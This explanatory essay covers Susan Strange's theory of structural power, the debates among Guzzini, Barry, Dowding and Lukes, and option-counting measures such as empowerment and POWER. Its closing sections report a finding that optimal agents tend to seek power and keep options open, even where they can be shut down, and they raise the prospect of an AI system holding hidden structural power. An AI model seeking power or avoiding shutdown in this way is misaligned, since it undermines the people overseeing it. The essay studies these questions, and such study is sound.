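# Structural power: control over the frameworks of the global economy, and whether measures of an agent's options can detect it

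## Susan Strange's theory of structural power

Structural power is the power to shape the frameworks within which others have to act. These frameworks are the rules, standards, infrastructure and terms of access that determine what others can do and what they must give up to do it. The idea belongs to international political economy, which studies how states, firms and markets affect one another across borders. Its best-known statement comes from Susan Strange (1923–1998), a British scholar who came to academia from journalism. She reported from the White House for *The Observer* and wrote for *The Economist*, then later did research at Chatham House, an international affairs institute in London. In 1978 she became the first woman to hold the Montague Burton chair of international relations at the London School of Economics. Gwynn's *Trade as a Secondary Structure* dates the most important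 part of her theoretical work to her ten years in that chair.

Strange held that in the modern world economy, structural power matters more than the ability to make a particular government or company do a particular thing. She held that it has four sources: control over security, production, credit and knowledge.

### The quarrel over American decline

Strange developed the theory to dispute the claim that the United States had lost its hegemony, the dominance that had let it organise the world economy after 1945. From the 1970s onward, many American scholars assumed that this loss had occurred and blamed it for the disorder they saw. Realists such as Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner, who start from the rivalry of states, linked the decline to the decay of international regimes, the rules and procedures that governments agree on in areas such as trade and money. Liberals such as Robert Keohane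 also accepted the decline, and asked how countries might go on cooperating without a leader. In *The Persistent Myth of Lost Hegemony*, Strange (1987) examined four structures of the world economy and concluded that the United States was dominant in every one.

Those who argued that American power was declining pointed out that, between the early 1950s and the early 1980s, the American share of world output fell from 40 to 22 per cent and the American share of world exports of manufactures fell from 30 to 13 per cent. Strange (1988), in *States and Markets*, her fullest account of the theory, did not dispute that the shares had fallen. She thought the starting point was misleading because Europe and Japan had still not recovered from the war in the early 1950s. She also thought it odd to count manufactures while leaving out banking, insurance and data services, where American firms were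 strong and profits were high.

Strange's main objection was that shares of output measure only what is produced within a country's territory. She wrote that judging American power this way is like judging the Ford Motor Company by the output of one factory. When an American company opens a plant abroad, its production there counts as foreign, but its managers still carry American passports and American courts can still summon them. When a foreign company sets up in the United States because it needs access to the world's largest market, it comes under American authority. On this reasoning, the American share of output can shrink while American authority grows.

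This criticism of the indicator is hard to fault, but it is much weaker as proof that American power had held up, because a flawed indicator can't show whether that power rose or fell. Strange thought American authority had increased, but she presented this as a guess based on conversations with corporate executives. In their 1988 reply, *Lost hegemony?*, Milner and Snyder added that her article's argument depended on a *Business Week* table she had misread, though they allowed that the argument was "not necessarily incorrect". According to *Structural Power, Power*, an annotated bibliography of her writings, Strange answered that the evidence to settle the matter could in theory be compiled but would be too difficult to collect. Her claim therefore remained unsettled, and the difficulty of measuring structural power dates from the theory's beginnings.

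### Two kinds of power

*States and Markets* defines relational power as textbooks of the time did, as the power of A to get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For example, Germany made neutral Sweden let German troops cross its territory in 1940, and the United States dictated the terms for the Panama Canal. In such cases we can identify who applied pressure, who gave way, and what was conceded.

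Structural power often works without one party directly pressuring another. Strange's short definition is "the power to decide how things shall be done". Her first example is grain. Buyers and sellers of wheat and maize can protect themselves against price swings by dealing in futures, contracts that fix today the price of a later delivery. The United States had structural power over this way of trading. The Soviet Union, a planned economy that disliked speculators, accepted it whenever it bought grain, and no American official had to pressure it to do so.

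Her second example is Lloyd's of London, the insurance market. Lloyd's lets small insurers pass big risks on to reinsurers, the large firms that insure other insurers. The biggest risks therefore collect in the few countries and firms large enough to carry them, and anybody who needs cover has to accept that way of doing business. Because neither of her examples needs a treaty, Strange insisted that structural power includes more than the power to set an agenda or design an international regime.

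The two kinds of power are connected, because a party to a relationship has more power within it if that party also determines what surrounds the relationship. Strange gives the example of a man who could be said to have power over a woman because he can knock her down. But if society gives him status, legal rights and control of the family's money, he does not need to threaten her. An observer who recorded only threats and concessions would therefore find very little power in that household.

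She preferred this distinction to the more familiar one between economic and political power, which she thought were hard to separate in practice. Nobody keeps political power for long without the means to buy things and raise capital, while economic power depends on the legal and physical security that political authority supplies. Authority within a company also resembles political authority, in that a middle manager obeys the company president much as a private obeys a general.

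### The four structures

Strange defined each of her four structures. But as Haggart and Germain (2025) point out in *Strangely inspired*, she never defined the word "structure" itself, though she used it constantly. They reconstruct her meaning as a set of institutional arrangements that marks off an area of activity and determines how people normally make decisions there.

The security structure is the framework of power that arises when some people provide security for others. It works through fear. Whoever can protect people from violence, or threaten them with it, gains a say in other matters, such as the distribution of food or the administration of justice, and the greater the danger seems, the more people will give up for protection. Today the protector is usually a state, though Strange also cites the Mafia, which levied a kind of tax on those it claimed to protect. During both world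 wars, the British and American navies stopped neutral merchant ships and seized vessel and cargo unless the master could show a "navicert", a certificate that Allied authorities had approved the voyage at its port of origin. The navies' guns gave the Allies relational power over each ship, which the certificate turned into a general rule that traders followed.

Production is the structure that Marxists had always put first. Strange defines it as the sum of all the arrangements that determine what people produce, who produces it and for whom, by what method and on what terms. A class that can decide these things uses its position to write constitutions and laws that others find hard to overturn. In her view, the great change of her lifetime was that production for the world market was displacing production for national markets. Decisions once made within a country, under its government, passed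 partly to companies that could choose between countries.

Strange defined finance mainly as the control of credit, together with the factors that determine exchange rates. She argued that what people invest in an advanced economy is credit, which banks and governments can create as long as others have confidence in them. She thought the radicals had badly misunderstood this by assuming that capitalists must accumulate profits before investing them. Those who can create credit decide whether others may spend now and pay later. In her judgement, finance had grown faster than any other source of power in the preceding quarter of a century.

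The knowledge structure determines what knowledge people discover, how they store it, and who passes it on to whom and on what terms. Power in this structure comes as often from withholding knowledge as from conveying it. Strange's historical example is the medieval Church. People believed that the Church knew the way to eternal salvation, and it guarded the sacred books and the Latin in which they were written. This allowed it to discipline kings by excommunication, restrain lending at interest, and persecute as heretics those who claimed to have the same knowledge. This kind of power depends on consent more than the other three kinds do, since it works only on people who believe that the knowledge matters and that the priest or expert has it. Strange called it "unquantifiable" and the most underrated of the four.

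Strange's clearest example of how control of one structure supports control of another is Marshall Aid, the American programme for rebuilding Western Europe after the war. In 1948 the United States had the strongest conventional forces in Europe apart from the Soviet Union's, and it alone had the atomic bomb. But military power could not restart Europe's factories. For that, Europe needed food and machinery, which American producers had, and dollars to pay for them, which the American government could lend. It also helped that many Europeans believed Washington meant to build a better world for them as well as for Americans. Strange claims that the bomb alone would not have given the United States as much influence over the recipients.

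Hitler's march into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 illustrates the same point with a case of weakness. French forces were probably superior to Germany's in men and aircraft. But Britain and France disagreed about whether the Versailles settlement was worth defending, so the French forces stayed where they were.

Strange treats trade, transport, energy and welfare as secondary structures. They matter a great deal, but the four primary structures shape them.

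### A pyramid without a base

Robert Cox, a Canadian political economist and the other leading theorist of structural power at the time, agreed with much of this but, unlike Strange, treated production as the foundation. He argued that the class that controls production controls the state, and that states together make up the world order. Strange compared this view to a layer cake, with production at the bottom, the state in the middle and world order on top.

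Strange pictured structural power as a tetrahedron, a pyramid of four triangular faces, each touching and supporting the other three. She asked readers to imagine it balanced on one of its points, because a pyramid resting on a face suggests that this face is always the base. Realists wanted to treat military force as the base. Strange agreed that force prevails in the last resort, but observed that most relationships never reach that point.

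At the end of the book, Strange again refused to name a dominant structure. In one of her examples, a change in knowledge limited what states could do about security, because knowledge of how to make and use small computers spread so widely that Western governments had to change their rules on strategic exports to the Soviet bloc. In another, finance was the driver, as easy bank lending and official credit paid for arms sales to developing countries and made the Persian Gulf less safe.

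Because Strange's theory does not specify in advance which structure matters most, it can predict little, and it can be made to fit almost any result afterward. It is still useful as a list of four places to look and a reminder not to stop at the first. Cox's theory goes further because if he is wrong about production, there is some hope of showing it.

### Changing the range of choices

Strange's central claim is that whoever holds structural power of any of the four kinds, whether a navy, a bank or a church, "is able to change the range of choices open to others" without apparently pressing them towards one decision rather than another. She thought this made such power less visible.

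In Strange's account, changing the range of options can mean extending it as well as reducing it. The holder of structural power may give people opportunities they would not otherwise have had, as the United States did with its credits to Europe in 1948. The holder may also take options away, as a bank does when it refuses a loan, or the owner of a technology does by not sharing it. Or the holder may leave all the options in place but alter their costs and risks, so that some become easier to choose and others harder.

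Strange illustrates the last of these with a family. A parent tells a boy that he will get a bicycle for his birthday if he is good and studies hard. He is still free to go out and play with his friends, but his parents have used their control of the family budget to weight his choice toward studying.

The boy could study or play before the offer and can still do either after it, so he has the same number of options. His best possible outcome has improved because it now includes a bicycle. By any measure of his own options, he is at least as well off as before. Yet he may well spend the spring studying, and by Strange's definition his parents have exercised structural power over him.

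The example is flawed because an offer to one boy, meant to produce one piece of behaviour, looks very like A getting B to do something B would not otherwise do. Strange conceded that nobody can entirely separate structural power from relational power. The best defence of the example is probably that the parents control the budget before and after this offer, and that this control shapes what the boy can hope for even when they offer nothing. Strange did not make clear whether the parents must also intend this effect, and Stefano Guzzini, a theorist of international relations, later distinguished three meanings of structural power partly by whether effects are intended.

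### The oil companies and the producer states

Strange works out the case of oil most fully. By the 1950s seven large companies, the "Seven Sisters", dominated the international oil trade, with only Soviet and Mexican oil beyond their reach. Each controlled the whole chain from exploration and drilling through tankers and refineries to the final customer. The governments of Iran, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and other producers had granted them concessions, which were rights to look for oil over very large areas, in return for a royalty on what they extracted. The first such concession in the region was granted in Iran in 1901. These governments were poor and lacked the capital and expertise to run the business themselves. Even if they had run it, they would have had no means of selling the oil. The companies decided how fast to pump, and they priced the different grades of crude by reference to a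 "posted price" that they had agreed among themselves.

A government in this position could refuse and go without the royalties. But the royalties were so large compared with any other income it could hope for that they changed how it weighed all its options. For Strange, the companies' power lay in this effect, which did not require them to forbid anything.

Iran tried the alternative in 1951, when Mohammad Mossadegh's government nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The companies replaced the Iranian oil with oil from Kuwait and Iraq. According to Strange, the only result was a settlement after Mossadegh's fall, which weakened the cartel somewhat by letting several independent companies into a new consortium. The companies' power was hard to see in any one contract, because expelling them harmed Iran so much on account of their position in other countries, and the Iranian concession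 did not mention Kuwait. The case is less clear than Strange suggests, however. She mentions only Mossadegh's "fall", but the British and American intelligence services had helped to bring it about, which was a crude use of relational power.

The producing governments took two decades to find a way out. After a recession in 1958–9 left the market with too much oil, the companies cut their prices, which cost the governments 13.5 cents a barrel. In response, they founded OPEC, the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries, in 1960. For years it achieved little. In Strange's account, the balance shifted because the producers learned how the oil business worked and used the royalties the companies paid them to build up their own finances. In 1969 Muammar Gaddafi took power in Libya and threatened to expropriate any company that would not cut production and raise prices. Other governments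 followed with demands. In October 1973, during war in the Middle East, the OPEC states quadrupled the price.

Strange called this a "partial challenge", and she was right to be cautious. The states now owned the oilfields, but the companies still had the exploration technology, the refineries and the marketing, and they moved their investment to Alaska, the North Sea and Mexico. OPEC's share of world oil exports dropped from 70 to 30 per cent, and in March 1983 it had to cut its price by five dollars a barrel. By nationalising the fields, the governments had also taken on the risk of a falling market, a risk the companies did not mind giving up.

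The oil story fits Strange's theory well, but it does not show how much each cause contributed. Strange herself says that the very fast growth of demand in the 1960s gave OPEC its opportunity, and a sceptic could argue that scarce oil would have raised the producers' bargaining power regardless of what they had learned. Still, the order of events is hard to explain by formal rights alone, because the governments had the same right to refuse in 1951 as in 1973, while the consequences of using it had changed.

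### Firms as holders of structural power

Strange took some time to accept that firms such as the oil companies were political actors in their own right. In 1984, according to *Structural Power, Power*, she still regarded the state as the central decision-maker and thought that even multinational companies ultimately deferred to their home governments. By 1991, in *Rival States, Rival Firms*, written with John Stopford and John Henley, she was describing diplomacy as triangular: states dealt with states, states with firms, and firms with each other.

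In *The Retreat of the State*, Strange (1996) wrote that the head of a mafia family and the chief executive of a multinational mostly exercise relational power, while bankers and insurers mostly exercise structural power. The distinction evidently does not depend on size or menace. A chief executive gives orders and strikes deals, whereas an insurer who refuses to cover a certain kind of ship or building changes the plans of people the insurer has never met. The book's case chapters accordingly cover telecommunications companies, insurers, cartels, the six big accounting firms of the day, organised crime and international organisations.

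Strange treats anyone who changes the choices open to others as exercising authority over them, whether or not the law recognises it. This rule is far too broad, since it would give a baker who closes on Mondays authority over the neighbours. It needs a threshold, presumably based on how much the change harms people and whether they can go elsewhere. Strange's own cases nearly all concern services that their users could not easily do without.

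Gwynn notes that in the same book Strange also defines power in general as the ability to affect outcomes so that one's own preferences take precedence over those of others. This differs from changing what others can choose. A bank whose computers fail changes its customers' options for a day without getting anything it wants. A lobbyist may get everything he wants without changing anyone's options. Anyone who hopes to measure structural power therefore has to decide whether to measure influence over outcomes or changes in others' options.

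### The 2025 revision

Scholars still cite Strange, but mostly in passing. Haggart and Germain had an assistant review 884 articles from 2000 to 2019 that mention her. In nearly every year, the great majority treated her work as secondary, often citing her as one name among many. Haggart and Germain want scholars to use her theory again, and they revise it for that purpose.

Their main change is to put knowledge first. They divide it into two powers that Strange had treated as one. Knowledge-regulation is control over how people create, spread and use knowledge, and it resembles the power to grant or refuse credit. Knowledge-legitimation is the ability to determine what counts as valuable knowledge and who counts as an expert. They argue that knowledge-legitimation also affects the other three structures, because the people a society accepts as experts on finance or defence help set its aims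 in those areas.

Part of their evidence is that in 1994 the United States made an agreement on intellectual property, known as TRIPS, a condition of joining the World Trade Organization. This created the first enforceable global rights in patents and copyright. They also point to the belief that digital data can capture human behaviour objectively, which the media scholar José van Dijck calls "dataism". This belief favours programmers over economists and private companies over government departments.

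This looks like Cox's layer cake with knowledge as the new bottom layer. Haggart and Germain soften the claim by saying that the importance of each structure rises and falls over time, so knowledge may come first in the present century without being basic to power in general. Strange could have agreed with that version, because she always allowed that one structure might matter most in a given case.

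They also try to answer an objection from Carla Norrlöf, a political scientist who studies the power of the dollar. As they report it, Norrlöf says that Strange gives no clear benchmarks. Strange's classification of currencies, for instance, cannot separate political characteristics from economic ones, and Norrlöf judges it "theoretically questionable and empirically impractical". Norrlöf sees promise in the idea that an advantage in one structure can carry over into another, but finds no convincing account of how this happens.

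The reply is a procedure in which the researcher should first find the bargains that settle the rules of a field and list everyone connected with them, including those left out. The researcher should then assess the relative influence of the rule-setters, ask whose interests the final bargain reflects, and follow its effects into the other structures. Haggart and Germain apply this procedure to finance. In the late twentieth century, bodies of state officials such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision wrote the rules for new financial technology. Haggart and Germain argue that companies such as PayPal, Meta and Binance have since been setting the ground rules for private digital money, while governments struggle to regulate them.

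The procedure improves on Strange, who tended to assert where power lay, but it does not answer Norrlöf's question of how to assess relative influence. The third step simply instructs the researcher to assess it. The finance example does not settle the question either, because the paper presents it as a roadmap rather than as the product of deep empirical research. After nearly forty years, the theory has a better list of places to look for structural power but still no unit for measuring what researchers find there.

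### The question about AI

Other researchers, some of them in artificial intelligence, do measure power in units. An option-counting measure is any formal measure of an agent's power based on how many outcomes, or how much value, its own actions can reach. Two examples are empowerment, which is measured in bits of information, and POWER, which averages over many possible goals.

The AI industry has its own frameworks. Compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. The cloud is compute and related services that their owners rent out over the internet. A platform is a service on which other people build products or find customers, on its operator's terms. A technical standard is a shared specification that lets products from different makers work together.

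Suppose one firm rents out the compute, runs the platform or writes the standard. Its customers can do things they could not do before, so a count of their options goes up, and the firm may never tell them what to build. Such a firm, or an AI system in the same position, might still hold structural power that a count of options would not detect.

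## Objections to the concept: does structural power belong to anyone?

A firm that rents out compute or writes a standard at least controls something. A harder case for Strange's concept is a firm that profits from a framework it does not control. For example, a London law firm that drafts contracts for shipowners would benefit if the whole shipping trade wrote its contracts in English because everyone else did. A rival in Seoul would have to train its staff in a foreign language and pay for translations, while the London firm would not. The London firm did not create this convention and could not change it, since its clients would leave if it began drafting in another language. It would still have an advantage every year, and theorists of power disagree about what to call that advantage.

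### One phrase for three things

In *Structural power*, Guzzini (1993) argued that scholars of international politics were using the phrase to mean three different things. The first, which he called indirect institutional power, is the ability to get one's way by deliberately changing the setting in which others bargain. The second, nonintentional power, is the capacity to affect people without aiming to. The third, impersonal power, is an advantage some people have because of arrangements that no agent controls.

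Guzzini's target was neorealism, a version of realism that borrowed its method from economics. Neorealists treat states much as economists treat firms, as actors with settled preferences who choose the best option their circumstances allow. Guzzini asked how much of structural power would fit into such a theory and concluded that only indirect institutional power would. This was awkward for realists, who regarded power as their own subject.

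### Changing the rules on purpose

The argument starts from the work of David Baldwin, a political scientist who applied economic reasoning to foreign policy. Baldwin held that a weapon or a sum of money gives its owner power only over someone who cares about it. A robber who threatens "your money or your life" has little power over someone about to commit suicide. When President Truman told Stalin in 1945 that the United States had an atomic bomb, Stalin feigned indifference, which made the bomb less useful to Truman in bargaining. Baldwin also held that a government cannot exchange one source of power for another as it can exchange money for goods. For example, the means to deter a nuclear attack will not make a country the leader of the Third World. He therefore thought that a statement about power meant little unless it specified who was subject to the power, on what issue, through what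 resources and at what cost.

If the value of a resource depends on the situation, an actor can gain either by acquiring more of the resources that count or by changing the situation so that what it already has counts for more. Stephen Krasner calls the second ability meta-power. In the passage that Guzzini quotes, Krasner defines relational power as the ability to affect outcomes and behaviour within a given regime, and meta-power as "the ability to change the rules of the game". His main case was Third World states' attempt to change the institutions through which they dealt with richer countries, because those institutions favoured the rich. The United States and Britain reacted by leaving UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organisation.

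The word is older than Krasner's 1985 book. Burns, Hall and McGinty (2016), in *The Social Power Paradigm*, trace it to sociological work of 1976 and also apply it to social systems that transform rules without anyone directing the change. Krasner's narrower usage is more helpful here because it always refers to power that somebody holds.

Meta-power fits easily into a theory of agents who make choices. An actor still wants something and chooses to pursue it by changing the rules. The London law firm clearly has no such power.

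Guzzini nevertheless found the concept too narrow. Krasner took the existing rules as given and looked for power only where somebody was trying to change them. The Third World's campaign therefore counted as an exercise of power, while the rich countries, which the rules already suited, seemed to be exercising none. Krasner's wording allows a partial answer, because an ability to change the rules exists whether or not its owner uses it. But to find an unused ability, a researcher has to judge what would have happened if its owner had tried to use it, and the historical record rarely settles that.

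### Effects that nobody aimed at

Guzzini's example of nonintentional power is the currency crisis of September 1992. The European Monetary System kept its members' exchange rates within agreed limits. German reunification had raised inflation, and changes in the government's budget dealt with only part of it, so the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, raised interest rates to deal with the rest. The higher rates helped set off a speculative attack on the British pound and the Italian lira, and so much money crossed borders that central banks soon judged it too costly to keep intervening.

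The Bundesbank was trying to control German prices, and nothing in the account suggests that it wanted to drive down the pound. Yet Britain and Italy had to adapt to a decision that Germans had made for domestic reasons. Germany's weight in the system also let it avoid some of the painful adjustments that other members had to make. Guzzini says that Germany managed a transnational currency as if it were a national one.

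Baldwin's framework cannot treat this as power, because it defines power as a causal chain from what A intends to what B does. An effect that A did not intend falls outside the chain. A theorist who uses the framework can still study the effect, but must classify it as part of the surroundings or as an accident. Guzzini explains the restriction with the political scientist William Riker's distinction between two ideas of cause. The first works like a recipe and identifies what somebody can manipulate to produce a result. The second includes everything the result depended on. Baldwin chose the first because he wanted to advise policymakers.

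This choice affects whom people hold responsible. If the fall of the pound was an accident, nobody in Germany is responsible for it. Strange wanted to show that governments whose decisions do this kind of damage abroad could have decided differently.

Guzzini keeps such effects within the concept of power by drawing on the political theorist Peter Morriss, who defines power as a capacity. People have power over an outcome if some action open to them would bring it about, even when they do not know this. Morriss thinks this unknowing power is what matters when "we want to work out what people might do to us". The Bundesbank could have set a lower rate, so the power belongs to it, whatever it intended.

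Central bankers almost certainly knew that higher German rates would put pressure on other currencies, so the example is better evidence of effects that nobody wanted than of effects that nobody foresaw. The sociologist Dennis Wrong would count foreseen side effects as power, but not unforeseen ones. Guzzini rejects that boundary because it favours the viewpoint of those who exercise power over the viewpoint of those who bear its consequences. For measurement, he is surely right, since it is easier to observe what a rate rise does to other countries than to establish what a committee expected.

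The London law firm has almost no power of this kind. Every contract it drafts in English gives the next shipowner a slightly stronger reason to use English too, but the convention would survive if the firm closed.

### Advantages that nobody controls

The firm's advantage is an example of impersonal power. The political economists Stephen Gill and David Law found this kind of power in markets. Because the world has many governments and no world government, owners of capital can play one country off against another, and markets strengthen their position without anyone directing it. The theorist Richard Ashley found impersonal power in what people take for granted. In Guzzini's illustration, any Western politician since the Munich agreement of 1938 has been able to invoke "Munich" against a compromise with a dictator, but no politician controls how strongly the comparison influences the public.

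Guzzini agrees that a study of power would be poor if it ignored such things, but he objects to calling them the power of whoever benefits. A free rider enjoys an arrangement without contributing to it, yet remains vulnerable to changes in it. Critics call inferring power from benefit alone the benefit fallacy. The London firm illustrates the fallacy, because it could do nothing to stop shipowners from switching to Mandarin.

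The opposite mistake is to treat every constraint on anyone as power. "Power" then means little more than "society", and no longer identifies anyone who could have acted otherwise.

His solution is to reserve "power" for the capacities of agents, including their capacity to produce effects they do not intend, and to use "governance" for the effects of shared practices that no particular agent controls. Indirect institutional power and nonintentional power therefore remain power, and only impersonal power becomes governance. He wants researchers to study power and governance together, because an arrangement that nobody controls may strengthen one side in a bargain. The London firm, for instance, could seek meta-power by using the extra profits it gained through governance to lobby for a rule that made English compulsory.

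In a later survey, *Power analysis*, Guzzini (2010) took a milder view of the benefit fallacy, writing that it arises only when power is supposed to be a cause. Someone who wants to understand how a system rules people has good reason to record whom it systematically benefits, without implying that the beneficiaries created the benefit or control it. He also warned that explaining an American victory by American "structural power" often begs the question, because the phrase does not show how the power produced the result.

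### Power or luck?

Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, called positions like the London firm's "luck". Lukes and Haglund (2005) set out his definitions in *Power and Luck* before attacking how others used them. Luck is the probability that you will get what you want without trying, and decisiveness is the amount by which trying raises that probability. If the London firm wants the convention to last another year, and the chance of this is 99 per cent whether or not the firm campaigns for it, then its luck is 0.99 and its decisiveness is zero.

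Decisiveness is still not the same as power, because it depends on what other people want. On Barry's definition, an actor has more power the more opposition it could overcome. To find the firm's power, we would imagine shipowners turning against English to varying degrees and ask whether the firm's efforts would make any difference in each case. The firm is lucky but powerless because its efforts would never make a difference. By the same reasoning, Mexico would not be more powerful than Costa Rica merely because its interests coincided more often with those of the United States.

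The political scientist Keith Dowding extended this approach to whole classes of people. He argues that only agents have power, though they have it within structures, so talk of structural power is either redundant or misleading. Some groups get what they want without acting because of how society is organised, and Dowding calls them "systematically lucky". His main example is capitalists. Regular elections give governments short time horizons, which prevent them from moving to a socialist economy, so the owners of capital benefit without having to intervene. Dowding allows that capitalists may also be powerful, and proposes testing this empirically by seeing whether they can respond when somebody challenges their interests.

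He applies the same reasoning to people who lose. He says it is a fallacy to conclude that because some people are powerless, others must be stopping them. US Steel polluted the air in Gary, Indiana, a town that depended on the company, and residents may well have feared that they would lose jobs if they campaigned for clean air. They needed pollution control throughout the United States, so that no town would suffer for acting first. That required many people to act together, and they could fail to do so without anyone preventing them.

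Barry did not accept this account of capitalists, although Dowding had built it on Barry's definitions. In *Capitalists rule ok?*, Barry (2002) started from the common view that consumers have power over producers and voters have power over politicians. He argued that any analysis that allows this view must also give the owners of capital power over governments. Replying to Dowding's criticisms in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) pointed out that Dowding accepted the power of voters, which Barry thought by far the most doubtful of the three.

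It is hard to see how Dowding can attribute power to voters but deny it to investors. A shopper who changes brands is usually not trying to discipline a manufacturer, just as an investor who moves money abroad is usually not trying to discipline a finance minister. But Barry's argument establishes only that groups have power. A single shopper or small investor has almost none. All the law firms that draft shipping contracts in English might together be able to change the convention, and in that sense they would have a power that the London firm lacks. But they might never be able to organise themselves to use it, which is the kind of problem that Dowding saw in Gary.

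Lukes and Haglund attack the idea of systematic luck. They say that appealing to chance or fate avoids explaining why some people keep winning. The Scandinavian countries are capitalist, but their welfare systems and distribution of income differ from those of other capitalist countries, which suggests that politics helps determine how much capitalists get. There are also reasons why workers find it difficult to act together. American law gave workers who tried to form unions weak protection against dismissal, and President Reagan broke the air traffic controllers' strike in the early 1980s. In the American South, racism kept white strikers from joining black workers against the mining companies.

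They also think Dowding defines power too narrowly by tying it to deliberate intervention. Investors who put strangers out of work exercise power over them without having them in mind. An actor may even show its power by doing nothing, as the United States did under George W. Bush when it declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

The complaint that luck explains nothing only partly applies to Dowding, who uses the word as a technical term for getting what you want without trying and does not need it to be a cause. The argument from history is stronger. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining valley, where mine owners and miners had once fought openly and the miners eventually acquiesced. In their reading, the owners' early victories gave them control over what people could put on the agenda, and later over what people thought worth wanting. An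 observer who arrived at the end would have seen the owners get their way without trying, which is luck by Dowding's definition, even though it resulted from their earlier use of power.

Even so, the reply does not imply that the London law firm is powerful. Lukes and Haglund hold that the powerful must be "capable of and responsible for" effects on other people's interests, and the firm is neither. On their approach, a historian would instead ask how English became the language of shipping contracts. If British shipowners and insurers once imposed it, they had power, and the London firm inherited an advantage from them.

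In a later paper, Lukes wrote that power "can be at its most effective when least observable". This may well be true, but it is a dangerous premise for research, because researchers can start to treat a lack of evidence for power as evidence of it. Lukes and Haglund recognise this danger and insist that researchers must show that power is present, with arguments that evidence could refute. But they do not supply a procedure for the hardest cases, where power has shaped people's wishes and nobody complains.

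Vrousalis (2020) suggests a way to attribute structural power to somebody without making the structure its owner. He describes it as a relation among those who hold power, those who are subject to it, and third parties, which may be people in certain roles or norms. The London firm benefits from a norm, but no one is subject to the firm's power. The rival in Seoul suffers from the convention, but it does not have to obey the firm or ask its permission for anything.

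### Where Strange's concept belongs

Barnett and Duvall (2005), in *Power in International Politics*, wanted a classification broad enough to include all these views. They define power as the production, through social relations, of effects that shape how far actors can determine their own circumstances. They divide it into four types using two distinctions. Power may work through interactions between existing actors or make actors what they are, and the connection between those involved may be direct or diffuse.

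| | Direct connection | Diffuse connection |
|---|---|---|
| **Between existing actors** | Compulsory power: one actor controls another, as a state does when it bombs a town | Institutional power: an actor constrains distant others through rules and procedures, such as those that set an agenda |
| **In making actors what they are** | Structural power: two positions define each other, as those of master and slave do | Productive power: shared ideas determine who counts as what, as the label "rogue state" does |

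The table uses "structural power" in a sense quite different from Strange's. A master exists only in relation to a slave, whereas the Soviet grain buyers in Strange's example existed, and wanted grain, before they dealt in American futures. Barnett and Duvall mention her in a note to their discussion of structural power, but in discussing global governance they use her account of American dominance to illustrate institutional power. Institutional power fits most of her work better, because she was chiefly concerned with the choices open to actors who already had aims. Her example of the medieval Church is closer to productive power, since the Church's teaching determined who counted as a heretic.

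If one actor completely controls an institution, Barnett and Duvall would treat the institution as that actor's tool and call the power compulsory rather than institutional. They think such cases are rare among international institutions, but this kind of control is probably more common among businesses, where a single company may own a marketplace and write all its rules.

The London firm has neither compulsory nor institutional power, because it cannot use the convention to steer anyone. But the convention helps determine who counts as a competent shipping lawyer, so Barnett and Duvall could call this productive power, even though the firm does not wield it. Guzzini would call it governance. Barnett and Duvall object that governance always involves power, so separating the two is a false dichotomy. They also misread Guzzini as restricting power to intended effects, when his proposal expressly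 counts nonintentional power as power.

Much of this disagreement is about terminology, but Guzzini's terms are safer for anyone who measures power, because readers will take a number attached to a firm to describe what the firm can do. If the number includes every advantage the firm happens to have, the London lawyers will appear powerful, and the number won't distinguish them from a company that could rewrite the rules.

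### Three questions for any measure

The three meanings call for separate questions, because a measure that answers one of them may be useless for the others.

A measure detects indirect institutional power if it counts an agent's ability to change the rules deliberately, even when the agent doesn't use that ability.

For nonintentional power, does the measure register how the agent's choices change what others can do, whatever the agent meant by them?

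For impersonal power, does a measure of an agent's options show who gains and who loses from arrangements that no agent controls, without counting the gain as the winner's power?

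## Formal measures of options and influence

Two research traditions have produced measures that could be applied to these questions. Option-counting measures come from robotics and artificial intelligence. Researchers who study voting and bargaining use influence measures, which rate a player by how much the outcome would change if that player's preferences changed.

Option-counting measures usually start from a Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent making a series of choices. The state is everything relevant about the agent's present situation. In the example of a railway traveller, the state is her current station and her actions are the trains she can board. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, so it reflects the timetable and the chance of a breakdown. The process is "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the present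 state and action, not on how she got there. A modeller can express a goal by attaching a reward to each state, and can use a discount rate to make later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state.

The railway company wrote the timetable, but in the traveller's model it is a fact about the world. This simplifies predicting the traveller but makes it harder to study the company.

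### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure of how well prepared an agent is. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv had proposed it in 2005. Empowerment is the maximum information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel, and here the channel runs from what the agent does to what its sensors pick up afterwards:

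empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action or sequence of actions, and S is the later observation. I(A; S) is their mutual information, which is how much seeing S reduces an onlooker's uncertainty about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could randomise its actions.

The number of available action sequences limits an agent's empowerment. Mutual information equals H(A) − H(A|S), where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before the observation and H(A|S) is the uncertainty after it. Since H(A|S) cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed H(A). Uncertainty about N possibilities is at most log₂ N, which it reaches when all are equally likely. An agent with k actions at each of T steps has kᵀ possible sequences, so its empowerment cannot exceed T log₂ k bits.

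Agents often fall short of this ceiling. A traveller choosing among four trains has at most two bits. If two of the trains go to the same town and she observes only where she ends up, she has log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Unreliable trains also reduce the figure. If there are two trains and each goes to the other's destination 11% of the time, she has only half a bit.

A score of zero means the agent cannot affect anything it can perceive, which Salge and colleagues regard as equivalent to death. They value the measure because it doesn't require anyone to specify a goal and applies to anything with actions and sensors, such as a person with a bank account or a bacterium surrounded by sugar.

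This lack of goals is also the measure's main weakness, because a choice among eight hats is worth three bits, the same as a choice among eight careers. Empowerment also counts only effects that the agent can perceive, which matters just as much for structural power. A bank that refuses a loan and never learns what happened to the applicant gains no empowerment from its effect on the applicant's life.

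### POWER

A second measure takes goals into account without requiring anyone to know which goal the agent has. Researchers disagreed about whether very intelligent AI systems would tend to seek power, or whether people who feared this were projecting human instincts onto machines. To make the question precise, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defined POWER as the best value an agent can attain, averaged over many possible goals and normalised. The paper proved that in many environments, including many in which someone can shut the agent down, most goals make it optimal to keep options open. The result applies to agents that choose perfectly, and the paper left its extension to trained systems to later work.

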